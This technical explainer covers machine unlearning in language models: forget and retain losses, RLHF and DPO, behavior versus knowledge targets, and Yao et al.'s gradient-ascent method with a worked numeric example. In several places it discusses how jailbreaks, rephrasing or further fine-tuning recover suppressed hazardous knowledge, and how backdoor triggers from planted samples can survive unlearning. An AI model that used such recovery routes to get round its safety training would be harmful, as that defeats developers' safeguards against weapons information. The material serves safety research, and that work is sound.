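# Unlearning harmful behaviors and unlearning factual knowledge in language models

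## Background: unlearning, forget sets and preference alignment

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that some part of its training no longer affects it. The idea began mostly with privacy, when a person asks a company to delete data it has already used to train a model. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, researchers now use the word for two rather different aims. One is to stop a kind of output, such as insults or help with crimes. The other is to remove information from the model. Much of the interest comes from the claim that unlearning can make a chatbot behave well for less money than the usual method, which trains the model on human preferences.

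### What a language model learns, and when

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Software then picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its outputs, so that real text becomes probable. For a text of $n$ tokens the loss is

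$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}; \theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $x_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. The loss is low when the model gave a high probability to each token that in fact came next. Training lowers it by gradient descent: many small changes to the weights, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest.

A model needs many facts to predict web text well, so it learns things that nobody chose to teach it. This training alone does not make it a good assistant. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Developers close that gap in post-training, the shorter stages that follow pretraining.

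Researchers debate how much post-training adds. The "superficial alignment hypothesis" holds that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and capabilities from pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to answer in. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) made this measurable using the length of the shortest computer program that can reach a given score on a task with access to the model's weights. A shorter program means the model already contains more of what the task requires. For models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of the tasks, which covered mathematics, translation and instruction following. Pretrained models could already reach strong scores, but typically only with programs of megabytes to gigabytes. Post-training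 made those scores easier to reach, cutting the program length by several orders of magnitude.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the insides of models before and after post-training. They gave a model a false statement ("The city of Seattle is in France"), copied in one internal activation from a run on a true one ("The city of Paris is in France"), and checked whether the model's verdict changed from false to true. The locations where copying an activation changes the verdict are where the model holds the relevant fact. For Llama-3.1-8B, the maps of these locations before and after post-training correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets, but the direction in activation space that governs refusal of harmful requests differed between the two versions.

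The strong form of the hypothesis is probably overstated. Critics cited by Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that performance on many tasks keeps rising with a lot more fine-tuning, which is hard to explain if only the format changes. Du and colleagues also found that post-training develops some new representations of knowledge alongside the old ones. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that in some models, the information available at the position where the model answers declined after post-training, so the hypothesis fits a model's representation of a text better than it fits the model as a whole. These findings are all compatible with the weaker claim that most knowledge comes from pretraining and post-training mostly changes how the model uses it.

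### The original definition of unlearning

The term "machine unlearning" dates from 2015, when Cao and Yang, in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, called for systems that could run, after a deletion, as if the deleted data had never existed. One of their examples was Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript. Retraining Zozzle to remove a polluted sample planted by an attacker took over a day. Cao and Yang rewrote the learning algorithm so that it depended on the data only through a small number of sums. Subtracting the bad sample's contribution from each sum then took less than a second.

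Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) explained in *Machine Unlearning* why deep neural networks have no such shortcut. Each update to the weights depends on all the updates before it, so the effect of one example spreads into everything that follows. Training is also random, partly because the order of the data varies, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. They therefore define unlearning by comparing distributions of possible models rather than two single models.

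Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the definition in the notation now common for language models. Let $D$ be the training data and $F$ the forget set, the part of $D$ whose effect the developer wants to undo. What remains, $D \setminus F$, is the retain set. Unlearning is exact when

$$\mathrm{Unlearn}(\Theta_D, F) \;\overset{d}{=}\; \mathrm{Train}(D \setminus F)$$

where $\Theta_D$ is the model trained on everything and the sign in the middle means "has the same distribution as". The model on the right is the retrained reference, the one that training from scratch without the forget set would have produced. Exact equality is rarely attainable at scale, so most researchers settle for approximate unlearning: they choose a measure of distance, either between weights or between outputs on some set of prompts, and ask that the unlearned model come within a set tolerance of the reference.

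The definition concerns the influence of particular examples and does not guarantee that the model will stop answering certain questions. If $F$ holds one article on a subject and $D$ holds fifty others, the retrained reference can still discuss the subject, and a correctly unlearned model should be able to as well.

### Why developers do not simply retrain

Retraining on $D \setminus F$ satisfies the definition automatically. *Making AI Forget You* (2019) compares it to the one-time pad in cryptography, a simple method that meets the strictest standard but is impractical to use. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) calls even partial retraining prohibitively expensive for models with billions or trillions of parameters, and a developer would have to retrain for every new request.

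Retraining a model without the unwanted data is expensive, and the original training pipeline or the records of where the data came from may no longer be available. For many unlearning targets, there is also no list of documents to leave out. For example, a developer who wants a politer model cannot identify the web pages that made it rude.

Bourtoule and colleagues tried to make retraining faster by splitting the data into shards and training a separate model on each, so that a deletion affects only one model. This was 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a dataset of shopping records and 1.36 times faster on ImageNet, a large image collection, where accuracy also fell. The scheme has to be in place before training starts, so it cannot be used on an existing language model.

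### Forget loss plus retain loss

What researchers do instead is continue training the existing model for a short while on a new objective with two parts. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, write the common template as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_f)\in \mathcal{D}_f}\big[\ell(y_f \mid x;\theta)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y)\in \mathcal{D}_r}\big[\ell(y \mid x;\theta)\big]$$

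The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over examples, and $\ell$ is the prediction loss, counted over the response $y$ to a prompt $x$.

The left-hand term is the forget loss, averaged over the forget set $\mathcal{D}_f$. Here $y_f$ is the response the developer wants after unlearning, such as "I don't know" or a harmless substitute. A developer can also train without a desired response and just make the original, unwanted response less likely. Gradient ascent does this by raising the loss on that response, and negative preference optimization (NPO) is a later, more stable method that does much the same.

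The right-hand term is the retain loss, averaged over ordinary examples on which the model should still perform well. Without it, a model could score very well on the forget loss by replying "I don't know" to every prompt. In practice, $\mathcal{D}_r$ is usually a modest sample of normal text or questions, much smaller than $D \setminus F$. Other penalties can replace the retain loss. In *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) penalize the distance between the new weights and the old.

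The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight training gives to preserving the model's existing behavior relative to forgetting. If $\lambda$ is zero, training does nothing to preserve that behavior. If it is very large, the model stays so close to the original that it forgets little.

This template is looser than the definition it is based on. The forget set need not come from the training data. Liu and colleagues allow harmful prompts with harmful responses, or examples synthesized to represent a concept, and they expect the effect to generalize to similar cases. The formula also leaves out the retrained reference. A low value means that the model responds as desired on the examples in the two sets. A separate test is needed to determine whether the model resembles one that never saw the forgotten material.

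### Preference alignment: RLHF and DPO

The usual way to make a language model helpful and polite is preference alignment, which trains it towards responses that people prefer. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Feng and colleagues still described as the primary method in 2026. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI set out the standard three-stage recipe when they turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, with 40 contractors as labelers.

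1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** Labelers write good answers to prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. This dataset held about 13,000 prompts.
2. **Reward modelling.** The model produces several answers to the same prompt and labelers rank them. A second network, the reward model, learns from these rankings to give each answer a score. This took 33,000 prompts.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The language model answers another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

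The reward model usually rests on an assumption about how scores relate to choices. If $y_w$ is the preferred answer to prompt $x$ and $y_l$ the rejected one, the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. Here $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. The reinforcement-learning stage then solves

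$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model as it stood after the supervised stage. The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the two have drifted apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Without it the model could wander off into strange text to which the reward model wrongly gives high scores.

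In 2022, InstructGPT proved much more helpful than GPT-3 but only modestly less toxic. Labelers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. When the prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the objective above has a known best solution. In that solution the score of an answer equals $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a quantity that depends only on the prompt. That quantity is very expensive to compute, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts one score from the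 other. Putting the result into the preference probability gives a loss that a developer can minimize directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each fraction measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since training began. At the start both logarithms are zero, so $\sigma$ gives one half. The loss falls as the preferred answer's fraction grows relative to the rejected answer's. Each step raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, and gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

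RLHF and DPO both need good answers as well as bad ones. RLHF needs the good answers twice, as demonstrations to imitate and as the better side of each comparison, and the DPO loss is undefined without the good answer $y_w$. Unlearning methods based on gradient ascent need only the bad answers. Feng and colleagues argue that these are easier and cheaper to collect, because users report them and red teams (people who try to provoke failures on purpose) produce many of them. The claim that unlearning is a cheap alternative starts from this difference.

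### Jailbreaks and attack success rate

A jailbreak is a prompt reworded or wrapped, for instance in a role-play, so that a safety-trained model answers a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Yoon and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that a jailbreak, a paraphrase or a switch to another language is often enough to recover content that a model had supposedly unlearned.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful or jailbreak prompts that still get a harmful answer. If testers send 200 such prompts and a human or automatic judge marks 30 of the answers as harmful, the rate is 15%. The rate depends heavily on which prompts the testers tried and how strict the judge was, so rates from different papers are seldom comparable. It also measures only outputs, so a model that refused every request would score zero even if its weights still held everything it had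 learned.

### An insult and a toxin

A developer has a behavior target when certain prompts should stop producing certain outputs. For example, a model that insults its users should stop doing so, but it can still know what insults are, and it needs to recognize them if it helps moderate a forum. Rafailov and colleagues make the same point about programming assistants, which should understand common coding mistakes in order to correct them but should not reproduce them in their own code.

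Liu and colleagues give an example in which Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, answers a question about producing a toxin in a field of crops. The question comes from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. The model gave a harmful answer before unlearning with NPO, and harmless, irrelevant text afterward. A change like that would be enough for the rude model if it held up across prompts. But information about making a toxin is itself dangerous, and someone who wants it can rephrase the question or, with a copy of the weights, train the model further. The developer therefore has a knowledge target, meaning that the model should no longer hold the information, however anyone asks for it.

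## Behavior and knowledge as different targets

To fix a rude chatbot, a developer has to name the prompts that matter, $X$, and for each prompt $x$ the set $B(x)$ of responses that the model should stop giving. Together these make up a behavior target. The model meets it when

$$\pi_\theta(B(x)\mid x)\;\le\;\varepsilon \quad\text{for every } x\in X$$

The left side is the total probability of all the unwanted responses to $x$, and $\varepsilon$ is the failure rate the developer will accept. For the chatbot, $X$ is anything a user might type and $B(x)$ is every reply that a reasonable judge would call an insult. The condition concerns only outputs, so it doesn't distinguish a model that can't write a devastating insult from one that can but almost never does.

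A knowledge target starts from a piece of information $K$. Let $Q(K)$ be every question or task on which having $K$ would help, and let $\theta_{\neg K}$ be a model of the same general ability that never learned $K$. The model meets the target when

$$\mathrm{score}(\theta,q)\;\le\;\mathrm{score}(\theta_{\neg K},q)+\varepsilon \quad\text{for every } q\in Q(K)$$

After unlearning, the model should answer questions about $K$ no better than a model that does not know $K$, whatever the wording or language of the question. Because the model should not hold $K$ at all, this also has to remain true after attempts to recover it. If a little further training on unrelated text brings the answers back, the information was still in the weights.

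$Q(K)$ is larger than it looks. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reports that a fact an unlearned model no longer recalls directly can often still be recovered by reasoning in several steps from related facts. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. Suppose the training data mention that Carlos is going to a party at Susan's house on Thursday and, elsewhere, that Susan lives in Philadelphia. A model can infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, although no document states it. Bogen and colleagues call this latent information. To remove it, a developer must remove one of the two premises, which may be harmless and useful for answering other questions.

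### What should go, and what happens in the weights

Developers choose whether to target a behavior or knowledge, but training may either suppress the target or remove it. Suppression stops the unwanted output under ordinary prompting but leaves whatever produced it in the weights. Removal eliminates the information or capability from the weights, so that recovering it takes about as much training as learning it from scratch. Both outcomes occur with both kinds of target.

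| | Suppression | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| **Behavior target** | A chatbot stops insulting its users. A jailbreak still gets fluent insults out of it. | An attacker planted training samples that make a model misbehave whenever it sees a trigger phrase. The developer retrains without them, and the phrase no longer does anything. |
| **Knowledge target** | A model answers questions about a toxin with irrelevant text. A reworded question or a short round of further training brings the right answer back. | A developer teaches a model facts about invented authors, then retrains it without one of them. The new model can only guess about her. |

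Whether the chatbot with the suppressed insults meets its target depends on $X$. It does if $X$ covers only ordinary conversation. If $X$ is anything a user might type, one jailbreak that reliably draws out insults is enough to miss the target, however rarely anyone uses it. The model with suppressed knowledge of the toxin misses its target, but it will pass a test that includes only the original questions.

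Both removal examples rely on retraining, which is practical only in special circumstances. The invented authors come from TOFU, a benchmark in which retraining takes little compute because the model is first taught a small set of questions and answers about fictional writers. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments across several kinds of attack and model architectures in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the behavior introduced by planted samples.

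### Hard cases

Insults are purely a behavior target, because they contain hardly any facts to remove. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) uses the sentence "Stephen King's first published novel is *Carrie*" to illustrate that one token can carry all the information to be removed, while the rest is ordinary English that the model should keep. The insult "Some village is missing its idiot" has no such token. Each word is harmless, and the offense lies in saying the sentence to somebody. A developer could treat abusive vocabulary as $K$ and try to remove it, but the model could still be rude in polite words.

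A model that has learned a great deal about nerve agents from its training data, but refuses every question about them, meets the behavior target for those questions. It misses the knowledge target entirely, because everything it learned is still available to anyone who gets past the refusal.

In the opposite case, a model complies with harmful requests but lacks the knowledge to answer them correctly. When asked how to make a nerve agent, it writes a confidently worded recipe that does not work. This meets the knowledge target, but whether it meets the behavior target depends on how the developer defined $B(x)$. If the policy forbids anything that looks like a recipe, the model fails on every request, and an automatic judge that relies on tone and format will probably mark its answers as harmful.

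Removing knowledge from a model also protects less than one might expect. Bogen and colleagues point out that a user can supply the missing information in the prompt, for instance by pasting in a recipe and asking the model to explain the difficult steps. A model that never learned the recipe can still reason about it. A developer worried about weapons therefore probably wants the model both to lack the knowledge and to refuse to help with information that users supply.

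Bomb-making instructions involve both behavior and knowledge. Stopping the model from walking a user through building a bomb is a fairly ordinary behavior target. To remove the knowledge, the developer must decide how much to take out. Some material is dangerous by itself and easy to identify, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, an example given by Bogen and colleagues. Much of the rest is latent, meaning it can be derived from other knowledge. They note that one can derive formulas for toxic molecules from a high school chemistry curriculum, and that removing all of high school chemistry to prevent this would go too far. The developer has to settle for a $K$ that covers the specialized steps and leaves the chemistry in place, so some of what $K$ covers will remain derivable.

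False answers are mostly a problem of behavior rather than knowledge. Liu and colleagues list reducing hallucination, meaning invented statements that a model presents as fact, among the published goals of unlearning. Sometimes a model repeats a falsehood from its training text. A developer could remove that falsehood from the model, but this would not put the truth in its place. More often the model has no relevant information and makes something up. Removing more information can only make this worse, and Yoon and colleagues concede that even a correctly retrained model may hallucinate about whatever it lost. In these cases the developer wants the model to say that it does not know, which is a behavior.

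Some methods for unlearning knowledge deliberately train models to give false answers. In one well-known attempt to make a model forget Harry Potter, researchers trained it on text in which "Skyball" replaced "Quidditch". Liu and colleagues warn that this can make it hard to tell a hallucination from a legitimate response.

Unlike the insult, a book page that a model can recite is stored information in a very literal sense. Yet the copyright holder may want only to stop the model from reciting it. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, built a benchmark called CleanSlate around this kind of request, with 4,616 songs from the American charts and 50 books. They give a model 100 characters of a work and count the passage as extractable if the probability that the model continues with exactly the next 100 is at least 0.001. This target is purely behavioral, since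 $X$ is a list of openings and each $B(x)$ contains a single string.

Jha and colleagues also use 12,088 questions about the works' content to check that the model retains its knowledge of them. After unlearning *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the model should still be able to answer that Harry sleeps in the cupboard under the stairs.

Unlearning that targets only a model's output can also remove facts that the model was supposed to keep. When six models were trained directly on the test passages with SimNPO, a variant of NPO, the number of extractable passages in the requested works fell by 99.4% on average. It also fell by 86.3% in works outside the request, and accuracy on the content questions dropped by 6.5 percentage points. The loss of knowledge depended on the method. On three models that were also trained with a different algorithm, UNDIAL, accuracy dropped by 2.6 points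 with UNDIAL and 9.6 points with SimNPO.

### The case for reserving the word

Yoon and colleagues think most of these cases should not be called unlearning. They would reserve the word for undoing the influence of a precisely specified forget set, with success judged against the retrained reference.

They argue that "forget harmful behavior" does not fit because somebody first has to decide what counts as harmful. For example, a chatbot could withhold only the step-by-step instructions for a bomb, or also chemistry that would help a bomb-maker. That choice is a matter of policy that the training data cannot settle, and two companies with identical training data could reasonably choose different policies.

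Yoon and colleagues argue that defining success is a more fundamental problem than specifying the forget set. Suppose a developer found every document about bombs and retrained the model without them. The new model might still derive some of the instructions from general chemistry. The deletion would be complete, since the model behaves exactly like one that never saw the documents, but the safety team would still consider it a failure. The team wants the model to stop giving the instructions whatever their origin, so it can't use the retrained model as its standard. On this view, stopping harmful answers is a form of alignment or output control, and researchers should call it that.

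Yoon and colleagues argue that "forget knowledge" depends on policy just as much as forgetting behavior does. As in the bomb example, someone has to decide what the model must forget. A request to forget that Paris is the capital of France doesn't settle whether the model may still say that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital of France. A request to forget Stephen King could cover his life, his novels, quotations from them, or discussion of the film adaptations.

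Some behaviors, however, do have a retrained reference, such as a response to a planted trigger or a skill that a model acquired from data it should not have had. Yoon and colleagues imagine a company that trains its model on another model's worked solutions to mathematics problems without permission, which makes it better at mathematics in general, and later has to unlearn those solutions. A model that refuses the original problems but still uses the same skill to solve new ones has not unlearned anything. If a model retrained without the solutions would lack the skill, the unlearned model has to lose it too, however useful it is. Yoon and colleagues therefore distinguish requests about particular data from requests about what a model should do or know, and either kind of request can involve behavior or knowledge.

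They sort the other things that researchers call unlearning into five groups, which they say can overlap:

- Output likelihood suppression trains the model to give selected responses a lower probability. Gradient ascent and NPO belong here.
- Internal representation obfuscation distorts the model's activations on the targeted inputs, so that its answers become unreliable or uninformative.
- Knowledge editing overwrites one answer with another, as in the Skyball experiment.
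- Behavioral refusal trains the model to decline or to reply "I don't know".
- Inference-time intervention leaves the weights alone and puts filters, extra instructions or limits on word choice around the model.

The claim that unlearning can replace preference alignment is based on a method that applies gradient ascent to prompts that invite harm, each paired with a harmful response. This method falls into the first group, and by this standard it is not unlearning.

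### The case for one broad word

Liu and colleagues define unlearning as eliminating the influence of chosen targets, and the associated capabilities, while preserving performance on everything else. They say that removing the influence of data matters most for intellectual property, while removing capabilities matters more for alignment and safety. Their overview of published work therefore includes toxic text, gender bias, private information, Harry Potter and hazardous biology as unlearning targets.

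Liu and colleagues use a scope instead of a retrained reference. If the goal is to remove toxic content, the prompts likely to elicit it are in scope, and the model's responses to them should change. Its responses to out-of-scope prompts, such as general knowledge questions and harmless conversation, should stay the same. This works well for a behavior target. It also allows requests that cannot be defined by a retrained reference. In the Harry Potter case, the model was meant to stop producing such content whether it had learned it from the novels, blogs or news. Retraining without only the novels would leave the blogs in the training data. However, the developer has to decide where the scope ends, and Liu and colleagues admit that earlier work often left this boundary vague.

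Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, also use the single word "unlearning", but they sort the methods by what their designers intend. Removal-intended unlearning aims to eliminate the model's internal knowledge of the forget set, or the trace left by training on it. Suppression-intended unlearning aims to restrict the model's output so that it behaves as if it did not encode this data, even if it still does. They put gradient ascent, NPO and some forms of model editing in the first class, and refusal training, training on wrong answers, interventions on prompts or outputs, and RMU in the second. RMU pushes the model's activations on forget-set text towards a random vector.

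If a data protection law demands removal, this sorting at least lets a company rule out methods that never attempt it. But Yoon and colleagues classify NPO and gradient ascent as suppression, while Ren and colleagues classify them as removal-intended. Both can be right, because the first label describes what the methods guarantee and the second describes what their designers intended. Ren and colleagues themselves report that no theory guarantees that gradient ascent removes anything, and that in practice it seems to suppress instead.

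Whether a developer intends to remove something or only suppress it also depends more on the particular use of a method than on the method itself. Running gradient ascent on a leaked phone number is an attempt to remove it. When the same algorithm is run on insults, there is little to remove, and the developer would be satisfied if the model stopped producing them. Conversely, RMU is classified as a suppression-intended method, even though researchers developed it to reduce hazardous knowledge.

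Ren and colleagues suggest that suppression may be enough for many commercial products, likely including those that filter harmful knowledge, as long as the model no longer reproduces the target knowledge under expected conditions of use. That seems right for a chatbot that people can reach only through a company's servers, but it is much less convincing for a model whose weights anyone can download. Bogen and colleagues note that such a model cannot include its own filters, and its new owner can train it on any data.

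Bogen and colleagues, a large group of computer scientists and lawyers, call removal and suppression "very different goals". They agree with Yoon and colleagues that suppression methods, which steer a model away from certain outputs, arguably have nothing to do with unlearning and look more like alignment. Their main warning is that removal, by which they mean leaving data out of training, guarantees little about what a model can produce. For example, the image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licenses. Its training set had no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it can still draw a recognizable Mickey because the set included people's own photographs of the character from places such as Disney World. So even the reference model, retrained without the targeted data, can still have the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove.

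Papers on "knowledge unlearning" easily overlook the gap between removing training data and removing knowledge. *KUDA* (2026) aims to remove target knowledge, but it defines that knowledge as a subset of the training data and seeks a model that behaves like one retrained on the rest. Such a model still contains every target fact that is repeated in the remaining data.

### What turns on the word

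The disagreement over vocabulary is smaller than it appears. Yoon and colleagues consider "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning" a reasonable compromise, as long as writers who use either term commit to a corresponding baseline and suitable evidence. They object mainly to papers that describe their goal as deletion but measure only whether the model has stopped giving certain answers.

The common benchmarks make this easy. TOFU includes a retrained reference model and tests whether the unlearned model differs from it in the probability assigned to the correct answer relative to wrong ones. Yoon and colleagues found that several later papers used TOFU without the reference and counted a missing answer as success. MUSE, a benchmark with six criteria, compares the unlearned model with a retrained one when it tests for privacy leaks, but scores memorization by how little the output overlaps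 with the original text. RWKU, which covers knowledge about famous people, and WMDP have no retrained reference.

A low score is hard to interpret without a reference. A retrained model may still get some of the forget-set questions partly right, so its overlap with the true answers is above zero. A model that refuses every question can score close to zero. It would then appear to forget better than the retrained model, which is the standard for forgetting, even though the two behave very differently.

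A claim to have deleted data has to be tested by comparing the model with one retrained without that data. Showing too little knowledge of the data counts against the claim as much as showing too much. When retraining takes too much compute, Yoon and colleagues accept a substitute if researchers state what it is, such as a smaller retraining study or the last version of the model saved before the data was added.

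To show that a model's behavior has changed, a paper needs a written policy that defines $X$ and $B(x)$, tests on fresh prompts that include jailbreaks, and a count of the harmless requests that the model now refuses. It does not need a retrained model. The natural baselines are preference alignment and refusal training, because they pursue the same target and a developer could use them instead. A paper that trains on harmful pairs and reports fewer harmful answers has evidence of a change in behavior, but no evidence about what the model still knows.

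Testing a claim to have removed knowledge requires a comparison with the ignorant model $\theta_{\neg K}$. Nobody has that model for real hazards, but its score is often predictable. On multiple-choice questions that depend only on $K$, it would do no better than guessing. Yoon and colleagues are right that a policy has to fix the scope of $K$, but that scope then determines the baseline, so knowledge targets are less arbitrary in this respect than their argument suggests. Chance-level accuracy on one set of questions is not enough to support the claim, which also needs tests that can tell suppression from removal. The difference in targets can also affect training. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) uses separate objectives for toxicity and for dangerous knowledge.

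## Unlearning from harmful prompt-response pairs by gradient ascent

In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) proposed the method behind the claim that unlearning can substitute for preference alignment. They intended it for a developer who has little computing power and can't afford to hire people to write good answers. They argued that such a developer should stop the harmful outputs first and leave good answers for later, because one bad answer among hundreds can make a user lose trust.

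Yao and colleagues define their goal by the model's behavior. On a harmful prompt, the unlearned model's output should differ as much as possible from the harmful response. Unlearning should carry over to similar prompts, leave answers to ordinary prompts as they were, and take far less compute than retraining. They acknowledge that this goal differs from the traditional one, and they compare the unlearned model with the original model rather than with a retrained one.

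### Where the harmful pairs come from

Each item in the forget set pairs a prompt that invites harm with a harmful response. One sample prompt in the paper is a request for the most efficient way to kill people. Developers can collect these pairs from user reports and red teams, and they can automate much of the work because a model without safety training will write harmful responses. For their experiments, Yao and colleagues took harmful questions and answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset from Peking University.

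Yao and colleagues treat the prompt-response pairs as samples of a concept, such as harmfulness, so the pairs need not come from the training data. The responses need not come from the model either. A model learns harmful behavior from text scattered across the web, which no developer could list, so the method relies on unlearning a small sample to also change the model's behavior on similar text. This spread would be a fault when deleting private data, because forgetting one person's records should leave similar records intact.

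Yao and colleagues describe gradient ascent as reverting the change that gradient descent made during training. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) objects that ascent on a forget set is not an inverse of the original training. If the model never saw a pair, as can happen when pairs come from outside its training data, there is no earlier step to reverse. Gradient ascent can only push the model away from certain outputs, starting from its current weights.

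### The three losses

Let $L(x,y;\theta)$ be the prediction loss summed over the tokens of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The tokens of the prompt do not count. Yao and colleagues found this much more effective than training on prompt and response together. From $L$ they build three losses. The first is gradient ascent on the harmful responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{fgt}} = -\sum_{(x_f,\,y_f)\in \mathcal{D}_f} L(x_f, y_f;\theta)$$

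The minus sign turns training around, so that lowering $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{fgt}}$ makes the harmful responses less likely. The next loss trains the model to answer the same harmful prompts with random, harmless text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rdn}} = \sum_{(x_f,\,\cdot)\in \mathcal{D}_f} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}_{\mathrm{rdn}}|}\sum_{y_r\in \mathcal{Y}_{\mathrm{rdn}}} L(x_f, y_r;\theta)$$

Here $\mathcal{Y}_{\mathrm{rdn}}$ is a set of responses to ordinary questions. A prompt about theft might therefore get an answer about astronomy. Yao and colleagues call this the random mismatch loss. The last loss keeps the model close to its original self on ordinary prompts:

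$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{nor}} = \sum_{(x_n,\,y_n)\in \mathcal{D}_r}\;\sum_{i=1}^{|y_n|} \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(\cdot \mid x_n, y_{n,<i};\theta_o)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x_n, y_{n,<i};\theta)\big]$$

where $\theta_o$ stands for the original weights. The two models appear in the opposite order from the KL term in RLHF. In this order the penalty is large whenever the new model gives a low probability to something the original thought likely, so the new model has to keep covering everything the original might have said. Yao and colleagues tried ordinary prediction loss on the normal data first and found that it did not preserve performance well.

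Each training step combines the three:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \lambda_1 \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{fgt}} - \lambda_2 \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rdn}} - \lambda_3 \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{nor}}$$

The "plain ascent" version sets $\lambda_2$ to zero and keeps the other two weights. Training ran for 1,000 batches of one or two harmful pairs, so it used at most 2,000 of them. The weights needed tuning for each case. On Llama 2, $\lambda_1$ was 0.05 for plain ascent and 2 with the mismatch loss.

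Yao and colleagues use the mismatch loss because a model can stop producing a harmful answer either by losing the harmful part or by losing the ability to write coherent text. The random responses are irrelevant but grammatical, so training on them should favor removing the harmful part while keeping the text coherent.

The other reason concerns the size of the steps. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on the harmful response and $r$ the gradient of the loss on a random one. A small ascent step of size $\eta$ raises the harmful response's loss by about $\eta\|g\|^2$. This is tiny when $g$ is small, as when the model is almost certain of the harmful response. Adding the mismatch loss changes the rise to

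$$\eta\|g\|^2 - \eta\, g\cdot r$$

which is larger when $r$ points away from $g$. Yao and colleagues hope that some of the random responses will do this by chance. The help is more limited than they suggest, because $g \cdot r$ also goes to zero as $g$ does, although more slowly than $\|g\|^2$.

### One step of ascent, worked through

Yao and colleagues use the prompt "How can I hurt people most efficiently?" to explain why gradient ascent is appealing. An unaligned model assigns high probability to next tokens such as "Gun" or "Poison". RLHF lowers these probabilities indirectly, over many rounds of good and bad answers, whereas gradient ascent lowers them directly.

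The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose only three next tokens are possible. One begins a harmful answer and has probability 0.70, one begins a refusal and has 0.20, and one begins nonsense and has 0.10. The model computes these probabilities from scores called logits, by raising $e$ to each logit and dividing by the total. The gradient of the harmful token's loss with respect to the logits is

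$$(0.70-1,\;\; 0.20,\;\; 0.10) = (-0.30,\;\; 0.20,\;\; 0.10)$$

An ascent step of size 1 adds these numbers to the logits. This multiplies 0.70 by $e^{-0.30}$, 0.20 by $e^{0.20}$ and 0.10 by $e^{0.10}$, which gives 0.519, 0.244 and 0.111. Dividing by their sum, 0.873, gives new probabilities of about 0.59, 0.28 and 0.13. Repeating the step gives the following, with rounded values:

| Steps taken | Harmful | Refusal | Nonsense | Next push on the harmful logit |
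|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.30 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.13 | −0.41 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.16 | −0.56 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.18 | −0.76 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.10 | −0.98 |

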